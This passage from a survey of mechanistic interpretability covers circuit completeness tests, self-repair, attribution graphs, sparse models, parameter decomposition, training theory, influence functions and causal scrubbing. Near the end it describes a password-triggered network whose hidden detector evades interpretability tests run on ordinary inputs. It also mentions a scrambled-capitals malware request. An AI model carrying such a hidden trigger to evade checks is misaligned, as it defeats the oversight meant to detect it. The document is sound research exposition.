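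The test of *completeness* exposes the omission by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. For the circuit containing only A, there are two sets to try:

| Heads removed (K) | Lead in the model | Lead in the circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Removing head A breaks a circuit that lacks head B, but it does not harm the model, which still has B. A circuit containing both heads passes the test because it matches the model whichever heads are removed.

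*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous, which redundancy also makes harder to test. In the circuit with both heads, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so under a naive test both would seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether, for each head v, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. If K contains B, removing A lowers the lead from 3 to 0, so A passes the test.

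A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, shows even more clearly why relying on faithfulness is risky. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, yet random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

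### When the network compensates

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete played. For middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally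 lower the leading answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

The effect also appears when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The measured repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that ablation improved the prediction.

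Part of the repair, possibly 30%, needs no spare component at all. Before computing logits, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head tends to make the activations smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. If the divisor changes from S to S′, and the head's direct contribution changes by Δ, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × Δ

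If the original logit is 15, Δ is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect.

Ablation therefore shows how the network behaves without a component, which can differ a good deal from what the component contributes when the network is intact. Whether a complete explanation should include backup heads depends on what it is meant to explain. An explanation of how the intact model chooses a name can leave out a head that acts only after other heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues' completeness test counts such a head, because the test compares ablated circuits with ablated models. In practice, the distinction between backup heads and name movers is not sharp, since four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before any ablation.

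### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

These scores are averages over many sentences, and GPT-2 small gets nearly all of them right. A circuit could therefore fail to reproduce all of the model's mistakes and still score well. To address this, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counted the mistakes separately and found 884 in 100,000 sentences.

The 26-head circuit, with all other heads set to their averages, chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Circuits from three automatic search methods had the same weakness. Across all four circuits, agreement ranged from 97.3% to 99.5% on right answers and from 11.4% to 41.7% on wrong ones. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that failed to reproduce a mistake gave the correct answer, which makes it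 a better account of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 small does it.

Zhang and colleagues got the circuit to reproduce many of the mistakes by restoring heads the original circuit had omitted, at 63 combinations of head and position in the sentence. On new sentences, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

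One of the missing influences was the object being given, which has no role in the original account. For example, in a sentence where John gave somebody a bone, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information the added heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". Substitutions like this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that the enlarged circuit newly reproduced.

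Circuits often reproduce a model's correct answers better than its mistakes, but not always. On a task about documenting Python functions, one automatically discovered circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. Mistakes also tend to be close calls, which small disturbances can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, the gap narrowed on several tests of science questions but persisted for every indirect-object circuit. Reproducing mistakes is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because a circuit may reach the same mistake by a different route from the model's.

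### Tracing features through one prompt

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit of heads does not show how individual features interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addresses this with attribution graphs, which trace influence from feature to feature. The method starts with a *replacement model*, in which a second network substitutes for the MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, this network uses a few active features from a large dictionary, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing existing activations.

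The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original on half of them does not fully explain it.

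For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. They add back its errors and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the divisors that rescale activations at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the corrections guarantee it. With the corrections in place, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these products.

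The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", gives a readable graph. In simplified form, its paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. This score is roughly the share of influence that comes from features in the graph, and is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test.

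Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs cannot explain them. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

Inactive features can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and a graph that contains only active features leaves out this suppression. Errors also leave gaps. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

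Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both the corrected replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the two models' mechanisms differed even though their outputs matched on the original prompt.

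### From one prompt to every input

A graph can be correct about one prompt and still reveal little about the network. When only x₁ is on in the small network, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the graph has a single path, from x₁ through h₁ to the output. The network with −2 and the network with −1 have the same graph for this input, although their outputs differ when both inputs are on. An explanation that covers all inputs has to include h₂, the point at which it becomes active, and its weight to the output.

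The weights between the replacement model's features are the same for every prompt, so they might supply a general account of how the features interact. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to understand. Some are only side effects of features sharing dimensions, and the weights leave out the many real interactions that pass through attention. Most connections did make sense when the researchers considered only addition, across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for answers ending in 5.

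### Networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train networks to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. They repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero during training, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall performance.

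One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. An explanation of how those components behave on all inputs would also have to cover the other 32.

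Gao and colleagues used their explanation of how a model handles nested lists to predict its mistakes. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. A longer text should dilute the average, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, even with no parts removed, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than matching the model's usual successes.

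Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also been unable to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also consider ablation to average values an imperfect test, and would want to use some version of causal scrubbing, which is stricter, before being fully confident.

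Sparse models may still help to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark, though this result is preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of a dense model.

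### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in an ordinary network's weights, which do not vary with the input, so such parts could belong to an explanation that covers all inputs. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used components that were each as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts smaller by splitting each matrix of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

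W ≈ Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations, Vᵢ, and adds to one direction in the outgoing ones, Uᵢ.

Many such sums are possible, so the method needs rules for choosing one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few pieces as possible. Ablating any combination of the pieces that an input does not need must also leave the output unchanged. In the small network, the weight of −2 is necessary when both inputs are on, but unnecessary whenever h₂ is 0, because any other value would then give the same output.

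The words "in any combination" matter when pieces cancel. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as necessary. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would miss a cancelling pair outside the circuit, because it removes only parts of the circuit. But it catches the redundant heads A and B, which the "any combination" rule can miss because, if A counts as necessary and B does not, the output is right with or without B. A thorough account of interactions would need to pass both tests.

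In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. During training, they searched for the most damaging combinations of ablations and trained the pieces to withstand them. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. Some pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads, and together they account for the kind of attention patterns that attribution graphs leave unexplained.

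With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. Ablating the unnecessary pieces reduced this to between 8% and 27%, depending on the method of ablation. The decomposition also failed against a determined search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they do not consider the present level adequate.

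How many pieces an explanation seems to need depends heavily on how it is tested. On one prompt, the model had to predict a closing angle bracket. Fourteen pieces were enough when all the others were ablated, but they failed completely under harmful combinations of the others. A larger graph for the same prediction included pieces that carry the output of one attention layer. When everything outside the graph was ablated, removing these pieces made no difference, and the bracket's probability stayed at almost 1. Removing them from the actual model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. The first of these two tests alone would have made the layer look irrelevant.

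The pieces are the same for every input, but these graphs still describe one prompt at a time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* works at a scope between one prompt and all inputs. It saves computing power by finding only the pieces the network needs for a chosen set of inputs.

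## What would it have to say about training?

Suppose two copies of the small two-input network have identical weights, but training produced one set and a person typed in the other. Both copies give the same output for every input, and every ablation or patch has the same effect on both. So if we know the weights, their history adds nothing to an explanation of why a particular input gave a particular output. Philosophers would say that the weights *screen off* the history, because the history affects the output only through them.

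The training history is needed to explain why the weights have their present values and to determine whether another training run would have produced a different network. Predicting the effects of further training requires the learning rule, the new data, the present weights and any running averages that the training method keeps, but not the rest of the history.

Someone who only wants to explain a model's present behaviour can therefore leave training out, but their explanation would still be incomplete by Railton's standard.

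### Understanding the recipe instead

Some researchers would explain training first, and perhaps only training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Programmers understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

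They explain the difference by compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. People have long tried to write down rules for judging a Go position, but no short set is known. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No short principle implies these facts, so a network that relies on them has to store them. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. The architecture, objective and learning rule fit into a few equations and are more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change the network or build another.

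The comparison is uneven because the code does not determine the trained network without the data. The same 100 lines would produce a very different network if they were run on photographs of tumours. The short recipe leaves out the data, yet Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information comes from it. They also consider the data incompressible and accept that nobody can communicate it in any straightforward way.

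With the code, the data, their order and the starting values, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training and arrive at the same weights. Like the computational trace of a single output, the record of that run would be exact and causal but would not show how the trained network is organised. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considered artificial networks for which researchers know the wiring, the learning rule and the entire training experience, and still treated what it means to understand them as an open question.

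Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day understand a trained ImageNet network. Their advice seems right for building or modifying networks, but it does not help predict what a particular network will do.

### One recipe, two algorithms

The recipe may not even determine which algorithm a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, as in "(()())". They excluded from the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. These two rules differ only on the excluded strings, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

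Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks with the same architecture, data and learning rule, varying only the starting values and the order of the data. Most learned to count, and some learned to check the nesting. On average, the networks classified 31% of the excluded strings correctly. Someone who knew only the architecture, data and learning rule could at best have predicted these proportions. To find out what a given network had learned, they would have had to test it on new strings or look inside it.

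### A case with an exact solution

Mathematics connects the training recipe to the weights in one simple kind of network, the linear network, whose layers multiply and add but never replace negative totals with zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied these networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The smallest two-layer example has a weight v from the input to a middle activation and a weight w from there to the output, so it multiplies its input by a = wv. If the correct output is always s times the input, s is the strength of the pattern in the data and a is the strength the network has learned so far.

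Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how quickly that adjustment reduces the error. For the squared error ½(s − wv)², and with very small steps, this gives

dv/dt = w(s − a)

dw/dt = v(s − a)

Each weight grows at a rate that depends on the other, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly at first. If they start equal they stay equal, and the learned strength follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

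Growth is slow while a is small, fast in the middle, and slow again as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which a pattern that starts at a₀ reaches half its final strength:

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at t = 1.33 and one of strength 1 at t = 3.45. At t = 1.33, the weaker pattern has reached about 1.4% of its final strength.

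In a network with many inputs and outputs, the correlations between inputs and outputs can be separated into patterns, each with its own strength. Under suitable conditions each pattern follows the equation independently, so the network learns the strongest first. If the middle layer is too small to hold every pattern, the network learns only the strongest. The theory explains which patterns the network learned, in what order, and why it didn't learn the others.

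It also separates the effects of the data from those of the starting values. The data determine the final value of the product wv, but v² − w² never changes during training, so the final weights still depend on their starting values. This can affect later training. A network with v = w = 1 and one with v = 10 and w = 0.1 both multiply their input by 1. If new data require multiplying by 2, wv at first rises at a rate of v² + w², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, so the second begins to adapt about 50 times as fast.

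The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, tiny training steps and starting weights arranged so that the patterns do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely predicted how linear networks with small random starting weights learn. It approximated one nonlinear network reasonably well on the same task, though they expected this to vary from problem to problem. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure as a gold standard for understanding deep learning. Such a solution remains far off. Linear networks cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

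### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Without such a solution, researchers can ask which training examples were responsible for a particular behaviour. They could remove each example in turn and retrain, but nobody can afford to retrain a language model millions of times. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the trained weights. For a training example z and a test example z′, the score is

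influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes as each weight changes, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the test example. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Removing z from training shifts the weights in directions that raise the loss on z, and H⁻¹ makes this shift larger in directions where the training loss is flat. A large positive score means that the shift would also raise the loss on z′, so training on z helped lower that loss.

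The estimate is well founded only if training has reached a minimum from which the loss curves upwards in every direction, and neural networks rarely meet that condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. The Hessian is also too large to use directly, with 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights, so researchers approximate it.

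Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern. For each case that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences had the property. For the pattern that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86% of the influential sentences had it. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure with the largest training set was 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was 35% in one body of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

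Sentences without the property were not necessarily mistakes, since "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn that a boy hurts himself and not herself. When the model was tested on a fact, about two thirds of the most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for instance Paris but not France.

The retraining itself suggests that models learn facts from many parts of their training data. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both of the things a fact connects, along with many that mentioned only one. About 400 of the roughly 660 facts that the Wikipedia model had learned survived. The filters may have missed some relevant sentences, but a model can also guess an answer from related facts or from how common the possible answers are.

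### From examples to circuits

Researchers usually use influence functions to explain a model's output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies them to a single component by restricting the formula to that component's weights and replacing the test loss with a measure of how well the component performs its function. It focuses on *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated text. If "A B" has occurred earlier and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

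Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14 million to 160 million weights, removing or repeating up to 10% of the training samples during the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them sped up their formation. Removing or repeating random samples made almost no difference. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup or the same few letters repeated.

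These samples affected when the heads developed far more than how strong they became. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them, and still developed when a random 95% of the samples in that period were excluded from training. The method also measures only direct effects on the head, so it misses data that affects an induction head indirectly, through the earlier heads it relies on to identify the preceding token.

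Wang and Murfet intervened more broadly, on a language model with 3 million parameters. They gave no weight in training to the tokens that their analysis linked to the induction circuit, many of which were in phrases that had already occurred in the same text. This almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving those tokens four times their usual weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three of them, compared with one or two in normal training.

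The two experiments are consistent if induction heads come from a regularity spread across all the training text. Removing a tenth of the samples leaves plenty of repetition to learn from, while ignoring the repeated phrases removes most of the training signal for induction heads. In that case, a ranked list of documents can help explain why a head formed early rather than late, but it is a poor explanation of why the head formed at all.

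### Watching circuits form

*Developmental interpretability* studies the training process. Barez and colleagues describe it as investigating whether capabilities emerge in distinct phases and which stages precede a given mechanism. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says that one of the field's core tasks is finding the training steps at which circuits form and stabilise.

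Much of this work uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Its main quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Suppose two weights move by u and v from their trained values. If the loss rises by u² + v², the nearby settings that keep the rise below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss rises by (u + v)², an increase in one weight can cancel a decrease in the other, so these settings form a strip whose area is proportional to the square root of ε. In general, the volume of such settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower λ means the weights need less precise values, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

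The theory predicts that, among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours those with lower λ. With n training examples, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. For 10,000 examples and a difference of ½, they are about 100 to 1. Bayesian learning is an idealised procedure that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, and it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training behaves similarly.

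Wang and Murfet tested it on the bracket task. They worked out which kinds of training string would make one rule more complex relative to the other, and added more of those that both rules classify identically. Strings chosen to favour counting made all 100 new networks count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings fell from 31% to 0.4%. Strings chosen to favour checking the nesting raised it from 31% to 49.7%. The theory correctly predicted why the first set worked, but not why the second did. The second set should have increased λ for the networks that counted, but it reduced λ for all the networks, most of all for those that checked nesting.

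Connecting the theory to individual circuits is harder in a larger model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components with which the language model Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They then examined 154 versions of the model saved during training. For each component, they measured how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in its weights, and how much ablating the component changed the predictions. The two measures tended to change together from one version to the next, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they replaced each component's ablation effects with the median for the whole model, which means the sensitivity measure was mostly following a trend that the components shared.

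At the end of training, an estimate of λ ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit. Another measure tracked changes in individual components closely, with a correlation of 0.97, but it comes from slightly scaling a component's output, which is close to a partial ablation. So far, easily measured geometry seems more useful for detecting that a model is changing than for identifying which mechanism is forming.

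Their checkpoints also show that some of the information in the network is present before training. A simple classifier could read the depth of nesting from an early layer before training had begun. The distance to the last unmatched opening bracket was barely readable at the start and became much clearer during training. An account of how a network acquired the nesting-depth feature would have to explain how the network came to use information that its random starting weights already carried.

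### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that solvable cases like the linear network are the beginnings of a general theory, which it calls *learning mechanics*. Researchers can directly inspect every ingredient of training (the architecture, data, objective and learning rule), but these ingredients interact in complicated ways. Physicists faced a similar difficulty with gases and dealt with it by predicting pressure and temperature without following every molecule.

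One regularity of this kind is that, in a standard form of training with a fixed step size η, the highest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Above that value, each step would overshoot the minimum along the most curved direction by more than the last, and theorists have shown how the resulting oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. This account of part of the training process is precise and testable, but it does not describe any of the network's features.

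Simon and colleagues accept such omissions. They want the theory to cover training, internal representations, final weights and performance together, but write that it "will not and should not aim to describe everything" and should give up detail for insight. They expect large language models to be difficult to explain, and hope that theories of smaller pieces will be useful in the meantime.

Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. A mathematical theory of training is too low-level to explain what a feature means, but it could explain how circuits form and establish when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions. Interpretability would give the theory specific things to explain, such as induction heads or the circuits that small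 networks learn for modular addition. They compare the role of training to that of evolution, without which the parts of an organism make little sense.

This programme would meet only part of the ideal. It might explain why language models develop induction heads, but not why a particular model has three of them or why they are in one layer rather than the next. Those details may depend on the starting values and the order of the data, as the choice between counting and nesting did. Whether they matter depends on the question. For example, predicting whether the next version of a model will share a dangerous flaw requires knowing whether the flaw comes from the data or from chance in one training run.

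The programme also depends on filling the gap that Lillicrap and Kording left in their recipe. In the linear network, a dataset affects learning only through the strengths of its patterns, so a few numbers can replace all the examples. Simon and colleagues think that networks often learn from a small set of such statistics, but they list finding them for natural data as an open problem. If a short summary exists for language, an explanation of training could be brief and nearly complete. But the explanation would have to be about as long as the list of facts if what a model learns is largely facts like those about balloons.

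## How can an explanation be tested for completeness?

Removing parts of a network can show which parts a task depends on, but not what those parts compute. Someone could list the right attention heads and still describe every one wrongly. A test of completeness therefore has to check the explanation's description of each part and whether anything left out affects how the network performs the task. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, which differ in what a pass shows.

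### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a particular activation holds S. The network's accuracy cannot confirm this, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers.

An *interchange intervention*, a form of patching, can help. The researcher makes the same replacement in the network and in the proposed algorithm, then compares the results. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing S with 9 in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when the researcher copies the activation matched to S from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a similar example.

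One swap is not enough. If the activation held b + c, the copy would insert 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add a = 1, and the output would again be 12. Copying from (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two possibilities, because the proposed algorithm would still output 12, but a network that adds b and c first would output 12 + 1 = 13. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

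These swaps test for causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model and on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it using a mapping with two parts. The first part gives each variable of the simple model its own group of activations, with no overlaps, and leaves any remaining activations out. The second part translates the values in each group into a value of the variable. Let τ be the resulting translation of the network's whole state, and ω the matching translation of interventions. The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

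τ(state of the network after i) = state of the simple model after ω(i)

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the abstraction is exact if the accuracy is 100% and approximate if it is lower. Because features often share activations, researchers may first rewrite the activations in new coordinates, for instance by rotating them. However, if the rewriting can be arbitrarily complicated, they could fit almost any algorithm to a network.

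The small two-input network shows how the test can expose an omission. Suppose a researcher says that h₁ holds the number of inputs that are on, and that the output is 1 if this count is 1 and 0 otherwise. This explanation predicts every output correctly, but it leaves out h₂. Copying h₁ = 2 from the run with both inputs on into the run with both off gives an output of 2, although the explanation predicts 0. Only 10 of the 16 ways to choose the two runs give the predicted output, an accuracy of 63%. If the researcher assigns the count to h₁ and h₂ together, all 16 match.

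An explanation can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. An account with only two variables, the input and the output, passes whenever it predicts the outputs correctly. The explanation of the adder can pass without describing how the network computes a + b. If the abstraction is exact, the simple model is true of the network at the simple model's level of detail, which may be very coarse.

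For a small enough network, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that computes whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, and replacing both intermediate variables at once allows 81³ = 531,441 combinations, which a computer can check. A language model has far too many inputs for this, so researchers estimate an explanation's accuracy from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, in which the statistical guarantee holds no matter when the researcher stops sampling.

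The score also depends on how likely each swap is to be sampled and how the researcher measures and combines mismatches. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open because some uses need perfect agreement on certain inputs and others do not. Some earlier work used the largest mismatch instead of the average, which is a much stricter test.

### Swapping everything the explanation allows

An interchange intervention leaves most of a run untouched. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety organisation, describes a test that replaces activations throughout the network. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

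- If an activation represents some quantity, the researcher can replace it with the activation from any input for which that quantity has the same value.
- If a connection is irrelevant, the researcher can send through it whatever a randomly chosen input produces.

The procedure starts at the output and works back to the inputs, making a random replacement wherever the explanation allows one.

When the adder runs on (1, 2, 3), S is 3. A researcher can replace the activation for S with the one from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3, and the activation for c with the one from (7, 7, 3), where c is also 3. If the explanation is right, the output is still 6, even though the two activations come from unrelated runs. But if the activation for S also carried a separate copy of a that later layers used, the replacement would change that copy from 1 to 0, and the output could change.

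The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's average performance with and without the replacements. A drop shows that the explanation leaves out something the network uses. Either a connection that was supposed to be irrelevant matters, or two activations that were supposed to be equivalent are not. Researchers can start with a vague explanation, make it more specific one claim at a time, and see which claim causes the drop. Redwood Research did this with a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and with induction heads in a two-layer language model.

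The replacements come from real runs because average values can be unrealistic. In the two-input network, h₂ is 0 for three inputs and 1 for the fourth, so its average is 0.25, a value h₂ never takes. If performance falls after a researcher inserts 0.25, the cause may be the unrealistic value rather than the loss of information.

Even if performance doesn't drop, the explanation may be wrong, as Redwood Research accepts. Scrubbing replaces a value of S only with an equal one, so it doesn't test what happens when S changes. Geiger and colleagues point out that it involves no interventions on the simple model, and in that respect it is less demanding than causal abstraction. Scrubbing also doesn't penalise an explanation for drawing too many distinctions. If a researcher wrongly says that the activation for S represents a and b separately, replacements can come only from inputs with the same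 a and b, so the output never changes. Errors can also cancel in the average if the replacements make some answers worse and others better.

### What sampled inputs leave open

Both tests usually run on a sample of inputs, which may contain no example of a rare behaviour. If a network fails with probability p on each input, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. With a million tests and a failure rate of three in a million, this chance is still about 5%. A network with that failure rate could pass every test and then fail about 3,000 times in a billion similar requests.

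Looking inside the network does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a network behaves badly whenever its input contains a certain password. The part that detects the password stays inactive on ordinary inputs. An explanation that omits this part could still pass causal scrubbing, because the replacement activations come from the same ordinary inputs, none of which contain the password.

### Proofs that cover every input

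A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove statements of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

Two proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how the network works. One runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but can take an enormous amount of computation. The other shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. Gross and colleagues therefore judge a proof by its length, roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the lower bound b, and by its tightness, which is b divided by the true accuracy.

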